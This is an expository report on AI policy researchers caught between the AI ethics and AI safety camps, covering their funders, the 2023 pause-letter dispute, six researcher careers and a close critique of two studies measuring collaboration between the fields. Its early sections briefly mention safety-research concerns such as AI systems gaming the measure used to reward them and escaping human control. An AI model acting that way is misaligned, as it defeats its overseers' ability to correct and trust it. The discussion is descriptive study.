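# AI policy researchers between the AI ethics and AI safety camps

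## The two camps and the people who write AI policy

AI policy researchers study what governments should do about artificial intelligence and write for the officials and legislators who decide it. They work in think tanks, universities, charities and bodies close to government. Some design audits, in which an independent examiner checks an AI system or its developer against a stated standard. Others work on rules for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, or on laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Readers, funders and critics often sort these researchers into one of two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. People in both camps worry about what AI will do to people, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which harms deserve attention first.

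### The AI ethics camp

Researchers whom others place in the AI ethics camp study harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, the abuse of workers, and the power that a few companies gain from the technology. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the vocabulary of 1,775 papers from ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, and found terms for racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition almost only in the ethics papers. The ethics papers were also nearly alone in discussing subjects such as software that manages employees, data collection without consent, and people's lack of any way to contest an automated decision.

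Many of these researchers interview people affected by AI systems, involve them in design, or test products already in use for unequal results between groups. They borrow from critical theory and from science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies come about. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarize the usual diagnosis that automated systems absorb old inequalities and spread them at scale, so fixing the code won't be enough without support from institutions and regulators.

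The AI ethics camp has two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both running since 2018. Much of its money comes from general-purpose foundations. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, have pledged $500 million over five years to a joint programme (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). One of their five priorities is "security", under which they list driverless cars and automated credit decisions. In Europe, the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists support for 60 organisations across 27 countries, more than half of them social and environmental justice groups.

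### The AI safety camp and effective altruism

Researchers whom others place in the AI safety camp study catastrophic misuse, such as an attacker using an advanced model to cause mass casualties, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on machines that would far surpass human intelligence, and its technical programme to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper. The paper deals with the practical problems of stopping a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, gaming the measure used to reward it, or trying dangerous things while it learns. It also covers how people can supervise work they cannot check in full and keep a system reliable in conditions its training never covered.

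The two camps use different methods because they ask different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most forms of mechanistic interpretability (working out from a model's internal machinery how it reaches an output) were used only by safety authors, who were also the only ones to try monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of it appears as preprints and blog posts, so the two researchers had to add papers by hand from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

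Much of the money for this work comes from donors in or near effective altruism, a loosely organised movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. AFP, in an explainer The Standard carried in October 2026, traced the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. GiveWell, which two financial professionals started in 2007, compares charities by their results. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members give at least a tenth of their income.

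The effective altruism movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. Longtermism, loosely the view that a person in the far future counts morally as much as a person alive now, helped lead the movement to that last cause. Many in the Trump administration believe the movement feeds exaggerated fears about AI.

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reasons in a similar way. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and has given over $4 billion so far to causes including malaria vaccines, housing and animal welfare. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had worked on AI safety since 2015 and that its staff choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much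 philanthropic money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. A danger that could affect everyone, and that few other donors pay to prevent, scores well on these criteria. Staff admit that for such risks they learn little from a formal calculation for each grant and rely more on judgement.

These sketches oversimplify the people they describe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers mostly by where they appeared or which laboratory wrote them, so some of the contrast comes from that method. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call both pictures stereotypes and also object to the names. Biased policing is a safety issue for the people it affects, and longtermism is a position in ethics. The names are still useful for describing how people sort one another, which is how they matter in policy.

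### Distraction and neglect

The ethics camp argues that the safety camp's concerns are a distraction. Talent, money and public attention are limited, so on this view whatever goes to an uncertain future catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI systems harm now, many of them already marginalised. Roytburg and Miller describe the result as justice deferred until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues record a further charge, that companies gain from talk of extinction because it advertises the power of their products and draws regulators' attention away from copyright, privacy and pay.

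Safety researchers complain that the ethics camp neglects future risks. They argue that if AI systems may soon escape human control and nobody has a reliable way to prevent it, working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, an image Bristow and colleagues report. They also say their critics often respond with ridicule instead of argument. A more practical complaint is that engineers may find it hard to turn calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes in a model's training.

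Much of the dispute rests on one estimate. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and few present harms compare. Critics reply that nobody has evidence for that probability, and that the expected toll is no longer so large if the true chance is negligible. Agreeing on the number wouldn't settle the dispute, because the camps also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues find that safety research is mainly utilitarian, concerned with the welfare of the greatest number, while ethics research prioritizes the people who carry the heaviest burdens. The complaint that extinction risk distracts from present harms also assumes that attention is fixed, which some writers on the safety side dispute. I think the complaint has some force in policy, because officials have limited time and a bill can hold only so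 many clauses.

The quarrel was several years old when it reached the newspapers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on the dangers of large language models the letter cited, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They dismissed the risks in the letter as hypothetical and named harms it left out, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data and the concentration of power.

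The two texts are closer on policy than their tone suggests. The institute also asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and tools to mark synthetic media. Gebru and her co-authors agreed that synthetic media should be marked, and wanted companies to answer for what their systems produce. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either.

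Not every critic of the letter doubted that AI could contribute to catastrophe. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the institute cited, told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the same reporter that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

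### What AI policy researchers do

Policy research as a job is rather different from the work in either camp's papers. In a briefing, a researcher explains to an official, in a few pages or an hour's conversation, what some development means for an upcoming decision. In a consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a list of questions and invites written answers by a deadline, and think tanks send in many of the answers. Some researchers draft the exact wording of clauses for a bill, including the definitions that determine which companies a duty applies to. Some testify before legislative committees. Others go on secondment, working temporarily in a ministry or a legislator's office while still employed by their own organization, and may help write text that their colleagues will later comment on.

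An academic author can choose the question, wait for peer review and write for people who know the literature. A policy researcher usually takes the question from the legislative calendar and writes for busy generalists, and even excellent analysis is of little use the week after the vote. The researcher may succeed by getting one sentence in a statute changed, without public credit.

This kind of work still depends on research. The AI governance projects that Coefficient Giving offers to fund include studies of the details, advantages and drawbacks of policy options, and work to "distill, review, and translate" existing findings for wider use. Speed matters too. The Future of Life Institute had published a paper of policy recommendations by 12 April 2023, three weeks after the date on its letter.

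Studies of the two camps cover policy researchers poorly because so much of these researchers' output is briefings and testimony. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaboration stays inside one camp, but they counted only papers from academic conferences. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) opened their survey of AI safety and ethics researchers to governance practitioners "who may not publish", and 25 of their 93 respondents gave governance as their main area. But they recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so their sample probably leans towards people at ease with both.

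The two literatures also overlap on governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found authors in both who worry about weak international coordination and missing standards. But ethics authors treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and hold someone accountable, whereas safety authors want it to keep systems robust and reliable. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ethics authors ask who is accountable for the models and safety authors ask who might misuse them. An official writing a single rule needs both answers, and a policy researcher often has to supply them.

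### Where they work

The employers of these researchers differ a good deal in purpose and in closeness to government. The ones that matter most for what follows are these:

- The AI Now Institute, in New York, researches accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government; it also has a MacArthur Foundation grant of $2 million for work on national security and AI.
- Data & Society, also in New York, studies the social effects of data-driven technology.
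- The Center for Democracy and Technology, in Washington, defends civil rights and civil liberties through advocacy and work on legislation.
- The Partnership on AI brings companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations together for joint research.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, analyses technology and security for policymakers.
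- RAND is a large non-profit research organisation with a long history of work for the US military.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are Washington think tanks on defence and foreign policy.
- The Institute for Progress, also in Washington, promotes faster scientific, technological and industrial progress. In July 2026 its co-founder Caleb Watney moved to Coefficient Giving to oversee its work on US AI policy, among other things.
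- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit.
- The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, studies how data and AI can serve people and society.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models; until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.

In places like these, someone who came to AI through concern about racial bias in policing and someone who came to it through fear of extinction may end up working on the same clause about audits. This shared work may weaken the division between the camps, as each learns to take seriously the harms that worry the other. Or it may only hide the division until a legislature has to decide which harms an auditor must look for. The people involved may also divide along new lines, such as between those who treat AI as a matter of national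 security and those who treat it as a matter of rights, or between grantees of different foundations.

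## What it takes to belong to both camps, or to neither

Neither camp has formal membership, so any study of whether policy work brings them together has to start by deciding who belongs to each. In practice, people judge by the harms a researcher studies, their co-authors, their employers and funders, and whether each camp accepts them as one of its own. These criteria can conflict, especially for people who work in policy, and a confident label then usually rests on only one of them.

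### Four tests of belonging

The harms a person studies are the easiest to check, because papers are public, but someone still has to decide which camp each harm belongs to. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition that counts work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as safety work, even when its subject is bias, misinformation or privacy. By that definition, the ethics camp has been doing safety research for years. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with accidents, in which a system does harm that its designer did not intend. Much of the ethics literature falls outside that scope.

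Co-authorship is stronger evidence of agreement, because two people who write a paper together usually have to settle many disagreements first. That evidence weakens as the author list grows. When dozens of people contribute to a government report, their inclusion shows that the organisers wanted each of them there, but it is little indication of whether they agree.

A researcher's employer or funder thought the work was worth paying for, but that is weak evidence of what the researcher believes, since people take the jobs that exist and often change jobs without changing their views.

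A camp's acceptance shows in invitations, committee seats and what its members write about a researcher. Researchers cannot gain acceptance by declaring that they belong, and a camp can withdraw it after one bad-tempered exchange.

When the tests give different results, acceptance should probably count most toward membership, because a camp consists of people who recognise one another. The harms studied matter more for judging what the work is about. A strict reader could require someone to pass all four tests for each camp before counting them as a member of both, but very few people would qualify.

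### Crossing, brokering and staying out

Someone who works across the boundary addresses both camps' concerns in the same piece of research. A broker connects people who would otherwise not meet, for example by running a workshop or bringing together co-authors for a report, and may study only the harms that concern one camp. The same person often does both, but a good broker does not need a view on the substance.

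Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the tension between AI ethics and AI safety, which offer a way to distinguish researchers who belong to both camps from those who are neutral. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to deal with the substance of the dispute. In compartmentalized coexistence, they share conferences and committees, but each group pursues its own agenda. In critical bridging, they set out where they really disagree and look for problems they can still work on together. Coexistence is the easiest to mistake for bridging, because a person who sits on both kinds of committee may only be dividing up the labour ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment").

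Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers in their sample as disengagement and only 59 papers as critical bridging. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they had a language model score the papers, and a paper that never mentioned the other field got the lowest mark for engagement whatever the reason. Most of those papers were probably just about something else. A deliberately neutral researcher knows about the quarrel and stays out of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some sense in this, since it can protect a project's funding from political polarization, but it also leaves each side's caricature of the other unchallenged.

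The division into two camps doesn't fit the two remaining kinds of people. Some belong to another field, such as safety engineering or national security, and apply its methods to AI. Others carry a label that someone else gave them, sometimes because of one grant or job, and it may not match anything they have written.

### Six careers

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began by studying facial recognition. In 2019 she and Joy Buolamwini published a study of what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose products had shown biased performance. She has written papers with Gebru, Mitchell and Bender, three of the four people who wrote DAIR's reply to the pause letter. According to her published CV, she received a Mozilla Foundation fellowship of $120,000 a year from 2021 to 2025 and $500,000 from the MacArthur Foundation. She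 has worked at AI Now, the Partnership on AI and the Algorithmic Justice League, and sat on FAccT's steering committee.

Her CV also includes work on AI safety, though most observers would place her in the ethics camp based on the work described so far. It lists her as a delegate to the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, an adviser to Canada's AI safety institute, and a co-author of both the *International AI Safety Report* and California's report on frontier AI policy. In 2024 she gave a keynote titled "Safety, By Any Other Name" at a workshop on AI safety.

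Her research had already taken up the safety camp's own list of problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that carries her AI Now affiliation, matches three items from the 2016 list with real-world failures. It pairs safe exploration, or how a system can learn without doing damage on the way, with the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but crash investigators found that they "rarely did so".

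Raji and Dobbe used IBM's Watson as their case for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that is hard to check often. A Houston cancer centre had spent $62 million on Watson over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, Watson could not adjust its advice because the trial results included only four lung cancer patients. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the 2016 vocabulary captures a range of real failures but leaves out managers, users and the balance of power between developers and the people affected. They also wanted to count harms from making a system, such as poor pay for workers who label its data.

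The two co-authors, Dobbe and Raji, have since taken different positions on the safety camp's main reference work. Raji helped write the report, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to it. Raji has therefore written with people on both sides of that exchange. On her website she names neither camp. She describes her field as algorithmic auditing and her subject as the accountability needed for systems "to be deployed safely", which for her includes consumer protection, product liability and anti-discrimination law. Both camps have treated her as a member by inviting her, and her audit proposals draw on both.

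Heidy Khlaaf came to AI from safety engineering, where she checked software for systems such as nuclear plants. In 2022 she and four OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage among them, published a method for analysing the hazards of models that write code. She later became chief AI scientist at AI Now. In a 2025 paper, she and her AI Now colleague Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods with vaguer ones that tolerate more risk. The accusation can be read as an older profession's complaint about newcomers using its name. That reading is at least as plausible as the one her employer suggests, in which the ethics camp is attacking the safety camp.

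Brundage has a doctorate in the social study of science and technology, a field the ethics camp draws on. He then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded, and spent six years at OpenAI. He was the first author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), on how developers could let outsiders verify their claims. Its several dozen authors include Khlaaf and Helen Toner, and leading it meant bringing people together as much as doing research. People in his position are often suspected of holding views shaped by their employer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he largely conceded this, writing that people are right to question policy ideas that come from industry. He now promotes independent audits of frontier developers.

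Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, and she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, which compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had handled the release of their models and presented Anthropic more favorably. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that a board member should not have published it, and Toner defended it as academic work. When the board dismissed Altman a month later, many commentators attributed the decision to effective altruism and fear of advanced AI, and linked Toner to these through her earlier employer and her acquaintances. Toner replied that the board had acted because it could not supervise the company properly, and that it had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

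Jess Whittlestone's papers and employers link her to both camps, and no public quarrel explains why. She published on the limits of ethical principles at the ethics conference AIES in 2019. Two years later she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments should build their own capacity to monitor AI development. She moved from a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper she wrote with Carina Prunkl as a source on the conflict between the groups, which presents her as an observer of it.

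Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, led the work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), safety was already the blueprint's first principle, and it included independent audits and protection from discrimination. Nelson also uses the safety camp's vocabulary. On a podcast from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she and Green discussed a version of "alignment", the camp's word for making a system's goals match what people want (*Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, 2026).

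Some on the safety side regard this borrowing as hostile. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that most people in the field of AI bias scorn extinction risk. He guessed that this "faction" was broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to kill that work. He did not name Nelson, but Albergotti presents her as a leading advocate of the wider meaning and quotes her in response. She said that safety work had "always included a broad definition of safety", from academic researchers to the trust and safety teams at technology companies, and that the UK's institute had tried to narrow it.

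Both views have evidence. Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in a different field. Raji and Dobbe, writing from AI Now, also treated the term as narrow when they asked for an expanded framing. Bo and colleagues, however, trace both fields back to technology ethics and safety engineering, which are much older than either camp. Nelson is right about the word "safety" but has weaker evidence for the claim about "AI safety".

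| | Harms studied | Co-authors | Employers and funders | How others place them, and their reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji | Biased products, failures in use, frontier policy | Gebru, Mitchell, Buolamwini, Dobbe; experts on the *International AI Safety Report* | AI Now, Mozilla, MacArthur | Invited by both camps; calls her field algorithmic auditing |
| Khlaaf | Hazards of code-writing models, military AI | Brundage and other OpenAI staff; Myers West | Safety engineering, AI Now | Accuses AI safety organisations of diluting safety standards |
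| Brundage | Misuse, unverified claims by developers | Khlaaf, Toner | Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI | Suspicion of industry bias; accepts that it is fair to ask |
| Toner | Security, conduct of developers | Brundage, CSET colleagues | Open Philanthropy, CSET | Commentators blamed safety fears for the OpenAI dismissal; she denied wanting to slow the company |
| Whittlestone | Weak ethical principles, extreme risks | Prunkl, Clark | Cambridge, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Cited as an observer of the dispute |
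| Nelson | Discrimination, threats to rights and democracy | Lazar | White House, Institute for Advanced Study | Yudkowsky suspects the "AI bias" field of hijacking "safety"; she says it was always broad |

Raji comes closest to belonging to both camps. The harms she studies, her co-authors and her invitations all span both, and only her funding comes mainly from one. Khlaaf and Toner each have a profession that predates the dispute, so asking which camp they belong to wrongly assumes that the camps came first. All six people are prominent and hard to place, so their cases show that the tests can conflict, but not how often they do.

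### Why a camp polices its edge

Sociologists call arguments about who counts "boundary-work." Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for how scientists distinguish science from other activities when addressing the public and politicians. He studied this instead of asking what really separates science from those activities. Scientists pick out certain features of science, such as its methods or values, and use them to exclude others.

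Gieryn's best example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public money for science. Tyndall presented science as hard, useful fact when arguing against the clergy, and as pure theory when arguing against engineers, who were getting the credit for steam engines and telegraphs. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is both, and Tyndall's interests only determined which side he talked about.

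Gieryn expects professions to do boundary-work in three situations. A profession that wants to expand into another's territory emphasises the contrast with its rivals. One that wants to monopolise authority and resources calls rivals within its own field "pseudo" or "amateur". One that wants to protect its autonomy blames outsiders for the bad results of its work. He expected the same between specialties within science, so it is reasonable to try applying the idea to two camps that both study AI.

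Attempts to monopolise scientific authority are easy to find on the academic side. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work internally, compares the feeling to being suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". John Tyndall, the Victorian physicist, also set science apart from religion. *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, by Myers West and Kak, draws a similar line by describing the real risks of new technologies as "not science fiction".

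The safety camp tries to keep the term "AI safety" narrow. "Broadening definitions is usually foolish," Yudkowsky told Albergotti, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told him that people should say "deepfakes" if they mean deepfakes. This is milder than what Krueger describes, since neither called research on bias bad science, but the term they wanted to keep had just attracted a great deal of money and official attention. They also had a practical argument that does not depend on anyone's interests. Albergotti, who shares their view, points out that nobody asks the American workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and cut carbon emissions. He adds that biosecurity could lose support if conservatives come to see AI safety as "woke AI".

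### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, put that question in the title of an article in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarizes it as a case against a narrowly technical approach. They wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, and argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from it.

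Read as a bid for expansion, the article fits Gieryn's account well. It contrasts a narrow approach with a fuller one that social scientists and philosophers know how to carry out. The timing also fits, because governments and companies were investing heavily in safety, and a wider definition would make more people eligible for a share of the funding.

Lazar and Nelson's position fits the monopoly pattern badly, since they still included technical researchers. Four months later Lazar helped to run a meeting where, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), AI safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call that critical bridging, at least in intention, but it had limits. According to an account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, community advocacy groups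 are missing from much work on AI safety.

This case exposes a weakness in the idea of boundary-work. Gieryn's third example is a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, whose panel separated basic from applied research when it wanted to escape government secrecy rules and blurred the two when it wanted funding. If drawing a line and erasing it both count as boundary-work, almost any argument about definitions will qualify. The concept explains why people care so much about the word "safety", but not whose definition is better. The Uber case is more useful for that question. The company's managers ignored a working means of oversight, which supports Lazar and Nelson's point regardless of what they stood to gain by making it.

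Some on the ethics side also doubted their move. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole, much as Nelson would have wished. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, was uneasy, observing in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that even this speech tied policymaking firmly to "safe AI". Yet Data & Society's reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, lists Lazar and Nelson's article first.

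Some safety researchers have accepted the invitation. A paper by Curtis and colleagues builds on Lazar and Nelson's article, and its fourteen authors include Krueger, who had watched academics dismiss his field as fringe, and Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the 2017 safety tests that Raji and Dobbe cite.

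## How much research crosses between AI ethics and AI safety

Two pairs of researchers have tried to measure how much research crosses between the two camps, which one paper by fourteen people cannot show. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how papers from each camp treat the other. Both pairs report very little crossing, but their headline figures measure different things and need some explanation.

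### Scoring papers and authors by keyword

In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and kept every paper that matched at least one. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also produced many false matches (41% for safety, 56% for ethics). So they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main subject was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

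Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, and a paper with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. Papers with scores in between count as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75, so it is mixed, as is a paper with one of each.

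Authors are scored the same way, based on all their papers combined. An author with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as mixed. So does an author with nine pure safety papers and a tenth that also mentions "deepfakes", a term on the ethics list.

By this measure, 44.6% of the papers are pure safety, 45.9% are pure ethics and 9.5% are mixed. But among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51.0% are mixed, 27.0% are pure safety and 22.0% are pure ethics.

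The keyword lists classify policy papers poorly. "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "algorithmic audit" are ethics keywords, while "AI misuse" and "AI arms race" are safety keywords. A paper that proposes regulating models because terrorists might use them would probably be classified as mixed. A paper on licensing powerful models that mentions AI regulation but uses no safety keyword would count as pure ethics, even if its author worries only about extinction.

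### How 83.1% homophily fits with so many mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same group, among authors with at least two papers. They report homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. They take the overall figure to mean that over four in five collaborations join authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

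That reading can't be right if the study's labels hold. A pure safety author has only pure safety papers, and likewise for ethics. A paper written by one of each would count towards both their scores, so at least one of them would no longer be pure. A network of only pure authors would therefore have no crossing links and a homophily of 100%. The 16.9% of links that cross must involve people whom Roytburg and Miller elsewhere label mixed.

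The three homophily figures suggest how the mixed authors came to be included. Suppose the network has just two groups, with 100 links between them. If 73.5% of safety authors' links stay inside their group, there are about 277 such links. The same reasoning gives about 214 among ethics authors. In total, 491 of the 591 links are inside a group, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. The most likely explanation is that Roytburg and Miller put each mixed author on one side or the other, perhaps according to whether their score was above one half, but they give no rule for this.

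Under a rule like that, the two numbers are compatible. A person who scores 0.55 is classed as a safety author, and a paper they write with someone who scores 0.95 counts as a collaboration within the safety camp. Half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both fields, but most of them lean to one side and write with people who lean the same way. The pattern is real, because random pairing in a network with this mix of authors would put only about half the links inside a group.

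Some of the gap between 50% and 83% is built into the method, though. When two people write a safety paper together, they gain a link and the paper moves both their scores towards safety, so their labels would tend to match even if neither cared which camp a colleague came from. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random and by redrawing the links at random. Both tests break the connection between labels and joint papers, so neither can separate this effect from a preference for one's own camp. Scoring each pair of authors only on papers they didn't write together would separate the two.

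Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Homophily there is lower, at 71.2% overall and only 46.5% for safety papers. With only two groups, this means more than half of the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. They attribute this to a few unusual authors. But half of the regular authors are mixed, so people who have published on both sides may be fairly common.

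### The authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also took pairs of one safety author and one ethics author and found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1%. The results table ranks authors, but the abstract gives the study's other famous number as 5% of *papers* being responsible for over 85% of the bridging connections. Roytburg and Miller kept that wording when the study appeared in a conference proceedings in July 2026.

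The concentration also has little to do with the split between ethics and safety. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, 86.4% of the chains still ran through the top 5% of authors. In most fields a few senior people write with many others, so any chain across the field is likely to run through one of them.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors from the network raises homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7%. So the busiest collaborators cross between the camps more than their colleagues do, and the two sides would be further apart if these authors retired or moved on.

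Roytburg and Miller's figures contradict their claim that the bridges collapse much faster than in their randomised networks. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. It fell more in the randomised networks, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels and from 77.0% to 18.3% with redrawn links.

They also measured what share of author pairs are linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. The figure is 16.9% for pairs with one author from each side, below the 21.5% expected if labels were random. It is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be linked this way to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some of the apparent distance between the camps may come from ethics researchers working in small groups that rarely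 write with one another.

### Counting the four modes of engagement

In the October 2026 revision of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers into the four modes described above, based on how each paper treats the other camp's ideas. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read the full text of all but 19 papers and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the dispute between the fields. The integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, and the two scores together determine the mode.

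| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

The instructions to the model were strict. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, a technique from the safety literature, gets the lowest mark for engagement unless it discusses what safety researchers think. A paper that combines a fairness measure with a method for making models robust gets a low mark for integration unless it treats the two as concerns of different fields and connects them. Under these instructions, most of the papers Roytburg and Miller call mixed would probably count as disengaged. The two fields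 may therefore share a good deal of subject matter even though 95.4% of papers were classed as disengaged, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found overlaps in work on human values, transparency, benchmarks and malicious use.

About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mention the other field, but in both groups the great majority of these do so only in passing and count as disengaged. Ethics papers that mention safety are more often confrontational (5.5%) than safety papers that mention ethics (0.9%). One ethics paper, for example, argues that fears about loss of control presume abilities that the systems in use often lack. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them further.

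This asymmetry could mean that ethics authors are more hostile, or that safety authors are more polite in print and express their contempt elsewhere. The collection does not include the blogs and social media where much of the quarrel happens.

To check how far the model's sorting could be trusted, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh marked 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in the three rarer modes, and 100 disengaged ones chosen at random. Their agreement with the model was middling at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

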